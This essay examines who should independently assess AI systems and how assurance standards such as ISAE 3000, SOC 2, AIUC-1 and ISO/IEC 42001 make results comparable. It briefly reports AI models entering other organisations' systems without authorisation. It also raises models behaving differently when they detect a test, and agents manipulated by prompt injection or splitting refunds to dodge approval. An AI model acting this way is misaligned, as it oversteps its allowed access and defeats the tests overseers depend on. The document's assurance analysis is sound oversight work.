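# Independent assessors for AI systems and the measures needed to compare their results

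## What an outside assessment of an AI system is

In an outside assessment of an AI system, someone other than the developer examines the system, or the company behind it, and reports a result that other people can use. The result may be a certificate, an accountant's opinion on a company's procedures, or a number, such as the share of attacks that got past a model's safeguards. Interest in such work has grown along with AI policy. By January 2025, policymakers in nearly 70 countries had introduced more than a thousand AI initiatives, according to an OECD count cited in a joint paper by the accounting firm EY and ACCA, an international body of accountants. Many of those initiatives include assessments of some kind.

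### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement that creates no new regulatory requirements. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). By then, three of the signatories had disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without authorisation.

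The signatories made four commitments. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) includes most of their wording. None had a date until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on the deadlines listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The list of companies had included xAI in September, but by the December meeting it included xAI's owner, SpaceX, instead.

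| Commitment of September 2026 | Deadline of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as their developers intend, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
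| An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work | Hiring by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the work |
| An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and oversees the fixing of problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

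Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of vastly different rigour, because the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules, but the accord does lack these definitions. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects more broadly that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which may settle some of these questions. For now, a company could satisfy the words "independent external auditor or evaluator" with a global accounting firm, a certification body or a small start-up that attacks models to find their weaknesses,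 even though these would do quite different jobs.

### Parties and terms

ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for checking things against requirements, sorts assessments by the assessor's relation to the thing assessed. In a first-party assessment, the provider checks its own product. A second-party assessment comes from someone with an interest in using the product, such as a hospital that tests a diagnostic model before buying it. A third-party assessment comes from a body that is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the product.

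The internal team in the accord is therefore a first party, no matter how freely it may speak. The same is true of internal audit, which *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes as a management function that gives independent assurance over an organisation's governance. Internal auditors are independent of the teams they review but work for the same employer. An outside assessor usually counts as a third party even when the developer pays the fee, though whether the fee biases the assessor's judgement is a separate dispute.

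The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body founded by several frontier developers, holds that third-party assessments complement internal safety processes rather than replace them. Internal teams know their systems deeply, while outsiders bring independent methods and may notice what insiders no longer see. The Forum expects outside assessments to be most valuable for models near or past a threshold of dangerous capability, and for new kinds of safeguards.

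People use several words for this work interchangeably, though their meanings differ. *Evaluation*, in AI, usually means testing a model. An evaluator sets the model tasks or attacks it, then scores the outputs and reports the scores. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments this way, as evaluations of frontier models that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about safety-critical capabilities and safeguards. An evaluator can stop there and let others decide whether the scores are good enough.

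*Assurance* requires a further step. An independent practitioner judges a subject against stated criteria and reports a conclusion to people who rely on it.

The word *audit* means different things in different fields. Accountants use it mostly for the examination of financial statements, and certifiers use it for the review of evidence that comes before a certificate. In writing about AI, it can mean nearly any assessment, including a developer's attacks on its own model. This caused enough confusion that METR, a nonprofit that runs demanding tests on frontier models, published a note, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, to explain that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight.

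*Certification* is a body's written statement that a product, system or organisation meets a standard. *Accreditation* is formal recognition, usually by a national body, that a certifier or testing laboratory is competent and impartial. A developer may hold a certificate, and the certifier that issued it may be accredited, but the AI model itself is not accredited.

### The parts of an assurance engagement

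Accountants have defined assurance engagements in the most detail. Their international standard for subjects other than past financial information is ISAE 3000, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board issued in its current form in 2013. US accountants follow parallel standards for work that includes SOC 2 reports, which cover a service company's controls over security, availability, confidentiality, processing integrity or privacy. The table below compares the parts of an ISAE 3000 engagement with the outside assessment in the White House accord.

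| Part | Meaning | In the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Whoever answers for the thing under assessment | The developer |
| Measurer | Whoever measures or judges that thing against the criteria | The developer's internal team, or the outside assessor if it runs tests of its own |
| Practitioner | The independent professional who gathers evidence and draws the conclusion | The external auditor or evaluator |
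| Engaging party | Whoever hires the practitioner | The developer |
| Intended users | The people who will rely on the report | The board committee |
| Subject matter | The thing under assessment | The company's controls, monitoring and detection |
| Criteria | The benchmarks for judging it | Operation "as intended" |
| Evidence | What the practitioner collects, e.g., logs, documents, interviews, test results | Open |
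| Report | The written conclusion | Goes to the board committee; form open |

One company may fill several of these roles. In the accord, the developer is both the responsible party and the engaging party, and often the measurer. Under ISAE 3000, the practitioner cannot be the responsible party, and the responsible party cannot be the report's only intended user. A report to the company's own board can still qualify, because a board may want assurance about what the executives tell it. But the board's needs then shape the work, and a customer or regulator who later obtains a copy may not find what they need in it.

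It also matters who does the measuring. In an attestation engagement under ISAE 3000, the developer makes a claim, such as that its filter blocks 98% of requests for help with chemical weapons, and the practitioner checks it. In a direct engagement, the practitioner takes the measurement. The Frontier Model Forum makes a roughly similar distinction for AI. Its "confirmatory" assessments examine how the developer ran its own tests and whether its conclusions are well supported, and they may include repeating the tests. In "robustness" assessments, outsiders test the same safety claims by different methods. If the developer wrote all its test requests in English, an assessor who only reruns them will reproduce the 98% but learn nothing about requests in Arabic. A careful review of the method should catch the omission, and an assessor who uses new requests has a fair chance of measuring its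 effect.

### How strong the conclusion is

ISAE 3000 allows two levels of assurance, neither of which is a guarantee. For *reasonable assurance*, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states the conclusion positively, as in "in our opinion, the controls operated effectively in all material respects." For *limited assurance*, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and states the conclusion negatively, as in "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the controls did not operate effectively."

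A simple calculation illustrates the gap. If a control is meant to run every day over a long period but fails on 5% of days, a practitioner who checks 60 days at random has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of finding at least one failure. Checking only 10 days lowers that chance to about 40% (1 − 0.95^10), so the practitioner will probably find no failures even though the control fails about 18 times a year. ISAE 3000 prescribes no such sample sizes, and limited-assurance work often relies on interviews and comparisons of figures rather than on small samples. Even so, readers can conclude little from "we found no failures" unless they know how thoroughly the practitioner looked.

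ACCA and EY observe that some AI assessments include an explicit opinion, while others only summarise the procedures the assessor performed, without giving a conclusion. They ask for defined methods and clear terminology so that users can compare outcomes. The accord's commitment on outside assessment does not specify how strong the conclusion must be, so one signatory could meet it by commissioning reasonable assurance and another by commissioning a list of procedures.

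### What makes criteria suitable

A conclusion can be no better than the criteria behind it. ISAE 3000 lists five qualities that criteria need:

- **Relevance.** The criteria produce information that helps the intended users decide. A hospital needs to know how often a model suggests a wrong dose; the model's score in a mathematics competition will not help it much.
- **Completeness.** The criteria leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to change the users' decisions. A standard for refusing dangerous requests that covers only English is incomplete for a product on sale in forty countries.
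- **Reliability.** Different practitioners in similar circumstances can apply the criteria and get reasonably consistent results. "The safeguards are robust" fails this, because each practitioner must first decide what "robust" means.
- **Neutrality.** The criteria are free from bias. A developer that chooses the test attacks because its filter already stops them has not written neutral criteria.
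- **Understandability.** The intended users will not read the conclusion in significantly different ways.

The users must also have access to the criteria, since a verdict of "meets the standard" is useless to a reader who cannot see the standard. Of the five qualities, reliability most directly affects whether separate assessors reach the same result, and whether one assessor reaches the same result twice.

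The accord's own benchmark does badly on this list as it stands. An assessor can judge whether controls are "operating as intended" only after somebody has written down what the controls should do, how well and how often, and the accord leaves that to the company. The deadlines are also in an odd order, since companies must hire the auditor by 31 December but need not have their minimum internal standards in place until a month later. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner must establish that the criteria it expects to apply are suitable before it accepts an assurance engagement. An accounting firm that signs in December would presumably have to work from a draft, or take on some preparatory role first and accept the assurance work later.

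### Governance, controls and behaviour

An assessor may examine an organisation's *governance*, its *controls* or its AI system's *behaviour*. Governance covers policies, staffing and reporting lines. Controls are the procedures and technical safeguards that the organisation uses to prevent or detect failures. Behaviour is what the model does when people use it or attack it. ACCA and EY divide the field slightly differently, into governance, conformity and performance assessments. But conformity describes the criteria applied more than the object examined, because a law can impose requirements on a company's governance, its controls or its model's behaviour.

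A hypothetical developer has a filter that should block requests for help making a nerve agent, and its staff must review the filter's alerts every working day. The board has approved a policy and put a senior executive in charge, so an assessor of governance is satisfied. An assessor of controls picks 60 working days and finds a signed review for each. An evaluator then disguises 100 forbidden requests as fiction or translates them into less common languages, and 30 get through. All three results are correct. The filter raised no alert for those 30 requests, so the daily review could not have caught them, even though staff carried it out faithfully. Even if the model had refused all 100 requests, the test would not have shown whether an engineer could replace the model the next morning without approval.

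Desai warns that customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement of the system. Desai adds that technical evaluators know how models behave and assurance professionals know governance and controls, but neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess everything.

The accord's documents are inconsistent about what is to be assessed. In September the companies promised an assessment of their controls. In December, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they promised to set up an internal team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". That sounds more like an assessment of the models' behaviour, and more like ongoing monitoring than a single examination, though the grammar is ambiguous. The title of the article by Stan assigns the monitoring to the auditors, but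 the article's table of deadlines mentions monitoring only for the internal team. The difference matters because an accounting firm could do everything in the September wording without prompting a model, and evaluators could monitor model safety for a year without checking the company's controls.

### Two questions and four positions

Who, then, should assess AI systems, and what must the definition of a measure specify before anyone can compare two assessors' results?

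There are four main positions on who should assess AI systems. Some people favour accounting and security-audit firms, because these already examine companies' controls under professional rules and could add AI to their clients' existing audits. Others favour accredited certifiers and testing laboratories, whose competence and impartiality an accreditation body has already checked. Supporters of specialist evaluators argue that only people who know how frontier models behave, and who have deep access to the models and to the developer's internal information, will find the failures that matter. Sceptics doubt that any of these bodies can yet give assurance worth relying on, and they point to what happened when earlier laws made audits of algorithms compulsory.

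## The case for accounting and security-audit firms

Accounting firms already examine most of the large companies that build or sell AI. OpenAI and Anthropic, like most sellers of business software, give customers a SOC 2 report signed by an accounting firm. CPA Canada, the Canadian accountants' body, sees growing demand from "major players" for the same level of assurance about AI, according to Lexpert's *Accountants can help allay privacy, bias, misuse issues arising from AI*. Supporters of using accounting firms would meet that demand by expanding the work these firms already do.

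### What the firms already have

An existing auditor knows which team keeps the access logs, has signed the confidentiality agreements, and has probably disagreed with the client before. A new assessor would first have to establish this working relationship, which matters because the White House accord gives its signatories little time.

The firms also work under rules about evidence. AICPA (2025), the American accountants' institute, told the US government that these rules are developed through a transparent process with public comment, and that financial audits have worked this way for nearly a century. An accountant must keep working papers that another experienced accountant could follow. At US firms that issue SOC 2 reports, outside accountants also re-examine some engagements in a peer review, normally every three years. An accountant who signs a careless opinion can lose a licence,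 and clients, and sometimes other readers, can sue. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier CPAs as AI system evaluators* also cites the profession's duty of independence, which its licensing system enforces. No licensing body checks an AI evaluator's files, though the evaluator may well be more careful than the average accountant.

Buyers are also familiar with SOC 2 reports, which contain the accountant's opinion, a statement by management and a description of the system. A Type 1 report covers only the design of controls on a single date. The fuller Type 2 report covers how controls worked over a period, and lists each control with the accountant's test and the result. A bank's purchasing department already has people who read these reports, and they could read an AI section in the same format.

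Accountants are not always reliable. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the cybersecurity executive Zeltser, warns that firms compete for repeat business and that promises of "fast and easy" work have threatened the credibility of SOC reports. The official inspectors who review US audits of listed companies do not review SOC 2 work. A sceptic could fairly argue that AI assessments would follow the practices of the SOC 2 market rather than the stricter practices of financial auditing.

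### One combined engagement

Suppose a listed software company sells European banks an AI agent that answers complaints and pays refunds. The agent runs on a frontier developer's model, and refunds above €200 need a person's approval. An accounting firm already audits the company's accounts and writes its SOC 2 report, and the company now asks the firm to cover the agent too. *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, an article in *Compact*, a journal that KPMG publishes in the Netherlands, argues that such work has the same basic structure as an ordinary IT audit: scope, risk analysis, a work programme, testing and a report.

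Before accepting the engagement, the firm checks its independence. If its consultants designed the agent's approval rules last year, it would be judging its own work and would probably have to decline. The partner in charge also confirms that the team has, or can hire, people who understand the agent, and that suitable criteria exist, which are harder to find for AI than for most IT. Compact's article advises auditors to treat criteria as a starting point and adapt them to the system. It acknowledges that this can make audits inconsistent, so it recommends using recognised frameworks and being open about which criteria were chosen. In this example, the firm and the company agree on two written criteria: a person approves every refund above €200, and the agent breaks the bank's refund policy in fewer than 1% of attacks of specified kinds.

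The scope comes next and names the model version, the agent's instructions, its tools, the data it can reach and the dates. SOC 2 rules let a company "carve out" a supplier, so that the report describes the supplier's role but the accountant does not test the supplier's controls. If the company carves out the developer of the underlying model, the accountant examines everything around the model but nothing the developer does to it. The company can instead include the developer's controls, but this requires the developer's cooperation, which a small customer will rarely get. A firm working for the frontier developer itself would not have this problem.

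The team then lists what could go wrong. A customer's message might trick the agent into paying. The developer might update the model and change its behaviour. An employee might raise the €200 limit. The agent might split a €900 refund into five payments of €180, none of which needs approval. For each risk, the team looks for a control that should prevent or catch it. According to Compact's article, an auditor judges compliance with the chosen criteria, so some risks may stay out of scope. The split payments are an example, because they would satisfy the first criterion as written.

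To test the *design* of a control, the accountant follows a single refund from the customer's message to the payment. The accountant might find that the approval screen shows only the agent's summary of the complaint. An employee who follows the procedure would then approve a refund that the customer got by manipulating the agent. Sampling approvals would not reveal this flaw, because every approval would follow the procedure. After the company fixes the screen in March, the accountant tests how the control operates from April to September.

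To test *operation*, the accountant obtains a list of all refunds above €200 and compares it with the payment records to check that it is complete. Suppose there are 2,400. The accountant picks 60 at random and checks whether each was approved. If all 60 were, the accountant can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the refunds on the list lacked approval, as with the 60 days in the earlier example. The company changed the model or its instructions only 14 times in the period, so the accountant examines every change.

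Automated controls usually need much less work. If ordinary code blocks unapproved payments above €200, the accountant can test the block once or a few times and then check that nobody changed the code, because the same input will produce the same result. This doesn't work for a rule that exists only in the agent's instructions, such as "do not refund used tickets". A model may follow that rule 99 times and break it on the 100th. The accountant therefore has to sample the agent's behaviour, using larger samples than accountants are used to. Even if no test fails, the accountant needs 299 tests to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to be equally confident that it is below 0.1%.

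A bigger problem than sample size is that nobody can list all the attacks that customers will invent next month. The accountant drew the 60 refunds from a complete list, so they support a conclusion about all 2,400. The results of 299 attacks support a conclusion about similar attacks, but may be of little use in predicting how a system will handle a new kind.

For this part the firm brings in a technical expert. They agree in writing on the languages, the number of attempts, the tools and what counts as a failure. The expert runs 600 attacks, and 12 (2%) succeed. If the true rate were 1%, 12 or more would succeed only about one time in fifty. The partner reads some of the transcripts, checks the scoring and asks how the expert chose the attacks.

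Two of the 60 refunds lack an approval. Accountants call such failures exceptions. The partner wants to know why they happened. One system outage might explain both, but two unrelated lapses would suggest a wider problem. Two out of 60 is 3.3%, but with a sample this small, the true rate could be about 10%. The accountant may enlarge the sample or look for another control that would have caught the lapses, such as a daily comparison of payments and approvals.

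The opinion can be clean, qualified (acceptable except for a stated problem), adverse, or a disclaimer, which means the accountant couldn't get enough evidence to reach a conclusion. Here the firm would probably qualify its opinion on the controls and conclude that the agent failed the behaviour criterion. If the two sides had never agreed on a threshold, the firm could still report "12 of 600" without giving an opinion. *AI Accuracy*, from the Californian accounting firm Sensiba, offers this kind of report under the name "agreed-upon procedures". Such a report is narrower than an opinion, but more honest when nobody has settled what a good result is.

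### Which evidence carries over

Much of this work overlaps with audits that companies already pay for. Security audits, including SOC 2, check who can access and change systems, and resilience audits check whether a company can keep operating through failures and attacks. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms since January 2025 to test their systems, report major incidents and keep a register of technology suppliers. At least every three years, firms that supervisors select must also undergo a threat-led penetration test, in which testers imitate real attackers against live systems. DORA applies directly to financial firms, and to most AI suppliers through their contracts with those firms.

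Financial auditors check *IT general controls*, which cover access to, changes to and daily operation of the systems that supply data for the accounts. They also test models that produce figures in the accounts, such as a bank's estimate of future loan losses.

| Evidence an AI assessment needs | Security audit | Resilience audit | Financial audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can alter the model, its instructions or its tools | Access records | Little | Access records for systems that feed the accounts |
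| Whether someone tested and approved each change | Change records | Little | Change records for the same systems |
| What has gone wrong, and how staff responded | Incident records | Reports of major incidents under DORA | Little |
| Whether staff can restore the service | Some, if availability is in scope | Recovery tests | Backup checks |
| Whether attackers can break into the company | Ordinary penetration tests, where the company has them | Threat-led penetration tests, for selected EU financial firms | Little |
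| Whether suppliers are dependable | Supplier reviews | DORA supplier register and contract checks | Reports on suppliers that affect the accounts |
| Whether a model's data, assumptions and results hold up | Little | Little | Yes, for models that feed the accounts |
| How often the AI gives harmful answers or obeys an attacker | **None** | **None** | **None** |
| What the AI can do when a skilled tester tries to bring out its full ability | **None** | **None** | **None** |
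| Whether the AI behaves differently when it detects a test | **None** | **None** | **None** |

The savings in the upper rows are real, since Sensiba lets clients reuse evidence for controls that overlap with their other certifications. But this evidence applies only to the systems and dates that the earlier audit covered. A developer's SOC 2 report may cover the servers that handle customer requests but not the separate cluster where it trains its next model, and the training cluster matters more for many of the accord's concerns.

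DORA's threat-led tests come closest to covering the bottom rows, because testers who imitate attackers may try to manipulate an AI agent as a way into the bank. If they succeed, the bank learns of one path that worked, but not how often the agent would obey a hostile instruction. If the testers find an easier way in, they may never try the agent.

Financial auditors' work on models is their best technical preparation for assessing AI systems. For example, an auditor can compare last year's predicted loan losses with the losses that followed. Compact's article applies similar thinking to SmartLoan-App, a fictional AI system that decides who gets a loan. It combines reviews of how the company develops and monitors the system with statistical tests of the system's decisions, and it proposes fairness, reliability and security as criteria. SmartLoan-App also gives rejected applicants explanations,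 such as that they would have been approved with €500 more monthly income. An auditor could test this by adding €500 to the monthly income on the application and resubmitting it. General-purpose models are much harder to check this way because most requests have no single correct answer and there is no later loss figure to compare with the output.

### SOC 2 and AIUC-1

In October 2026, the AICPA tried to fill some of the empty rows by partnering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents. The partners describe their product as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, the start-up's standard for agents (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*).

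In a SOC 2 engagement, an accountant judges a company's controls against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria. Security is always in scope, and the other four subjects are optional. One of these, processing integrity, might cover a model's behaviour, since it concerns whether processing is complete, valid and accurate. However, the accountant judges this against the company's own objectives, so a company that promises little about its agent's answers can pass easily. Only licensed, independent accountants may do SOC 2 work (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*).

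AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. The controls cover risks that Zeltser places outside SOC 2, such as unauthorised actions by the agent and *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads. Fieldguide (2026), an audit-software maker certified in May, describes thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists controls that include third-party tests for harmful and out-of-scope outputs at least every three months.

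AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. A separate auditor gathers evidence on the company's controls and reports on them. At Sensiba, this includes reviewing production code, configuration and logs. Schellman, the accounting firm that Desai runs, became the first accredited AIUC-1 auditor in February 2026, and Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation in November. Either firm could also do a client's SOC 2 work. The auditor need not be an accountant, however. BSI, a British standards and certification company, offers the same audit of operational controls through its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. AIUC accredits these auditors itself, whereas outside bodies accredit the certifiers that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, which cover a company's management of AI.

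Schellman estimates that the assessment usually takes four to eight weeks. It starts with choosing which agents to assess, typically those with the most autonomy, the most sensitive data or the worst consequences if they fail. AIUC's team then looks for gaps and helps the client close them. Because AIUC also tests and certifies the agent, and may insure it, its role raises questions about conflicts of interest.

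AIUC-1 differs most from SOC 2 in its quarterly retests. A SOC 2 Type 2 report covers a past period, and the next one may be a year away. AIUC-1 combines an annual review of operational, legal and technical controls with quarterly attacks on the agent, according to Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit that added the certificate to its public registry in June. If a supplier replaces the underlying model on a random day, customers will wait about six weeks on average for the next scheduled test. That is much better than waiting a year, but still a long time for a bank whose agent has started to leak account details.

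Zeltser tells buyers to ask for the latest retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Buyers should also check which agent, model version, tools and data the auditor covered. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the seller decides what to submit. Some of the safety and society requirements also depend on judgement, and a company can satisfy them with documents alone. Those two areas are closest to the accord's concerns about dangerous capabilities, so those parts of a frontier developer's certificate would need especially careful reading.

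### What the firms sell, and which rules are changing

PwC (2025) launched Assurance for AI in June 2025. Its product page, *Building trust in your AI systems*, now offers an "AI Risk Report" under AICPA standards on whether a company designs, deploys and manages its AI to produce reliable outcomes. KPMG's services are more technical. CPA Practice Advisor's *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings* lists statistical testing of AI systems, validation of models' accuracy and assumptions, and formal independent assurance. EY's *Building trust through assurance in an AI-driven world* centres new services on governance, fairness, data sources and security. EY also published Duggan's (2026) *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*, which encourages boards to oversee AI more actively.

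These descriptions come from sellers, and a list of services is weak evidence that anyone performs them well. The services also vary a lot. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* covers a joint paper by the AICPA and CPA Canada. According to the paper, firms' current AI work ranges from impact assessments to tests of whether a model meets performance criteria. Lexpert reported that many firms were still only exploring AI assurance when the paper came out.

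KPMG has also been a customer. In August 2026, it announced that aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews KPMG staff to record what they know, had received an AIUC-1 certificate after more than 900 tests. A KPMG executive told CFO Dive that the certificate was "evidence of rigor" but did not eliminate risk. Even if an agent passed all of 900 random tests of a single kind, its true failure rate could still be about 1 in 300.

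The criteria for SOC 2 are also under revision. They date from 2017, with guidance that the AICPA updated in 2022, so companies have been applying them to AI agents that hardly existed in 2017. The AICPA proposed new criteria on 29 October 2026 and will take comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). In November it made a separate proposal on how companies should describe their systems in a SOC 2 report (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). The second proposal matters because readers learn from the description whether the report covers the model at all.

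The AICPA is also rewriting the general standards under which accountants conduct these engagements. Its standards board discussed comments on the drafts in August but had not approved final versions, according to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*. The accord's signatories must hire their assessors by 31 December, before the comment period on the SOC 2 criteria closes. Any that choose SOC 2 for the first round will therefore have to use the old criteria, add their own AI criteria, or also buy something like AIUC-1.

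### A prototype from Carnegie Mellon

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tried to design an AI engagement from scratch, though they borrowed the report format from accounting. They argue that existing tools usually examine either how people built a system or how it performs, seldom both. They require an assessment to cover both process and outcomes, include every stage and everyone involved, give assessors clear instructions, produce concrete recommendations, and have evidence that it works.

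Their prototype has four parts. A responsibility matrix sets out who should do what at each stage, from the decision to build the system to monitoring it in use. An interview protocol gives the assessor questions for each group, including leaders, developers, end users and affected communities. The assessor then uses a maturity matrix to rate the process and its results against best practices. A report template organises the findings and recommendations. An accountant would recognise most of this, but a SOC 2 engagement would not normally include interviews with people affected by the system's decisions, such as those it had turned down for housing.

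The team tried the prototype on two real systems: a tool that tags business documents in a large private company, and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. It also interviewed six experts with experience in AI assurance, auditing or governance. The team found early evidence that the framework was sound, usable in different organisations and able to identify problems specific to each system. It also learned that assessors need flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters.

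This evidence is encouraging but limited. The framework's designers ran both trials, and the experts judged how usable it looked without carrying out an assessment themselves. No two independent teams applied the maturity matrix to the same system, so the trials can't show whether different firms would give the same ratings. Neither system tested resembles a frontier model that can write malicious code.

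The prototype also fits accountants' independence rules less well than its report template suggests. Kim and colleagues count anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system as a third party, which could include an internal auditor. They also want assessors to work continuously with that team to reduce the system's risks. This may well produce safer systems than an annual assessment would, but an accounting firm that helped redesign the approval screen would struggle to give an independent opinion on it months later.

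### Relying on experts

Accountants can use specialists to audit what they don't understand themselves. An insurer's auditor uses actuaries to judge whether the insurer has set aside enough money for future claims, and an oil company's auditor may use a geologist's estimate of the company's reserves. AI evaluators could fill the same role, either as employees of the accounting firm or as outside specialists. This is the accountants' answer to the most common objection to them, which is that they don't understand AI.

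ISAE 3000 requires a practitioner who uses an expert's work to evaluate whether the expert is competent, capable and objective. For an outside expert, this includes asking about interests and relationships that could bias the work. The practitioner must also understand the expert's field well enough, agree with the expert on the nature, scope and objectives of the work, and evaluate whether the result is adequate, including the assumptions, methods and source data behind it. If the report mentions the expert, it must not imply that the practitioner is any less responsible for the conclusion. If the developer hired the expert, the practitioner must still evaluate the expert's competence and objectivity before using the work as evidence.

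Revised international ethics rules, due to take effect in December 2026, are even stricter. They bar an accountant from using an outside expert's work unless the accountant can first establish that the expert is competent, capable and objective.

These rules work fairly well for the refund agent. Most of the evidence concerns approvals, changes and access, which the accountant understands. The expert contributes one test with a clear definition of failure, and the partner can read a transcript and see whether the agent paid a refund that the policy forbids.

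They work less well when the partner can't tell a good test from a bad one. Suppose an expert reports that a frontier model failed to give useful help with a biological weapon in 500 attempts. The partner has to judge whether the expert tried hard enough, whether better tools would have changed the result, and whether the model withheld help because it detected a test. When an auditor relies on an actuary, professional examinations and standard mortality tables help the auditor answer the equivalent questions. AI evaluation has no licence and few settled methods, so the partner may need a second evaluator to judge the first, and would have to choose between them if they disagreed.

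Objectivity is also difficult, because the people who know frontier models best have often worked for the developers or depend on them for access. An accounting firm can ask about these ties, but if it rejects everyone who has them, it may have few qualified people left.

The reply fails entirely when the expert supplies nearly all the evidence that matters. ISAE 3000 requires the practitioner to be involved enough in the expert's work to accept responsibility for the conclusion, and the partner in charge must know the subject well enough to do so. A partner whose experience is in access reviews and approval records can meet that test for a refund agent. If the conclusion is about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, the partner would have to either become an AI evaluator or sign for work that only the evaluator understands.

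## The case for accredited certifiers and testing laboratories

An accounting partner who can't tell a good evaluation from a bad one needs help from someone who can. Supporters of accreditation want a separate body to examine an assessor's methods, staff and independence before anyone relies on the assessor's results. They argue that people should trust a certificate or test report because the assessor has passed this check. Buyers of lifts and electrical goods already depend on such arrangements, mostly without knowing it.

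### The chain from accreditation to certificate

In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Schellman Compliance, an affiliate of the accounting firm that Desai runs, had audited Anthropic and issued the certificate. ANAB, a US accreditation body, had examined Schellman's competence to do such audits. Accreditation bodies from other countries periodically evaluate ANAB.

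Those foreign bodies use ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, to check that ANAB is impartial and employs competent assessors. ANAB examines the certifier's procedures, staff qualifications, complaint handling and a sample of its client files, and observes some of its audits in person. Of these organizations, only the certifier audits the client, Anthropic, and ANAB has no reason to prompt Claude.

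Much of the pressure on certifiers to do careful work comes from the threat of losing accreditation, which puts their whole business in that field at risk as well as one client. But accreditation bodies review only a sample of a certifier's work. Suppose a certifier did poor work for 10 of its 200 clients. An accreditation body that reviewed five client files at random would have only about a 23% chance of picking at least one of the bad ones.

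Certifiers can also sell certificates without accreditation. BSI had certified KPMG Australia and other businesses by July 2025 (BSI, 2025). UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, did not accredit BSI for this work until January 2026, according to BMTA, a trade association for measurement and testing. A foreign accreditation body may have covered some of the earlier certificates. A buyer should look for the accreditation body's mark as well as the certifier's.

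### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A management system, in ISO's sense, is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines that an organisation uses to pursue its objectives. Under ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, an organisation decides which of its AI activities are in scope, assesses their risks and their effects on people, trains its staff, audits itself and corrects what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data quality, documentation and suppliers. The organisation can leave some out if it justifies doing so in writing.

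The certifier first reviews the documents, then interviews staff and checks records to see whether the organisation does what the documents describe. A serious failure blocks the certificate until the organisation fixes it. A certificate normally lasts three years, and the certifier returns at least once a year for a shorter audit.

The auditor would ask the company with the refund agent who assessed the risk of manipulated refunds, what they decided and whether anyone revisited the decision after an incident. The company could pass if it had measured a 2% success rate for attacks, accepted that rate for stated reasons and kept monitoring it, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on the rate. A competitor whose agent resisted every attack could fail if it had no written risk assessment.

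The certificate therefore contains no information about how well an AI system performs. Anthropic later reported that Claude models had got into other organisations' systems, which shows how little a customer could have inferred about Claude's behaviour from the certificate. The reports don't show that the certifier made a mistake, because it had never vouched for that behaviour.

UKAS accredits certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements specific to AI. BSI presents it as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers and cites a shortage of qualified auditors. BSI sells both the standards and the certificates, so it has a financial interest in their adoption, but others also report the shortage.

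The audit team must understand AI technology and its risks as well as management-system auditing, so experience auditing factory quality systems isn't enough on its own. Team members can combine their knowledge, which is easier than finding one person who has it all.

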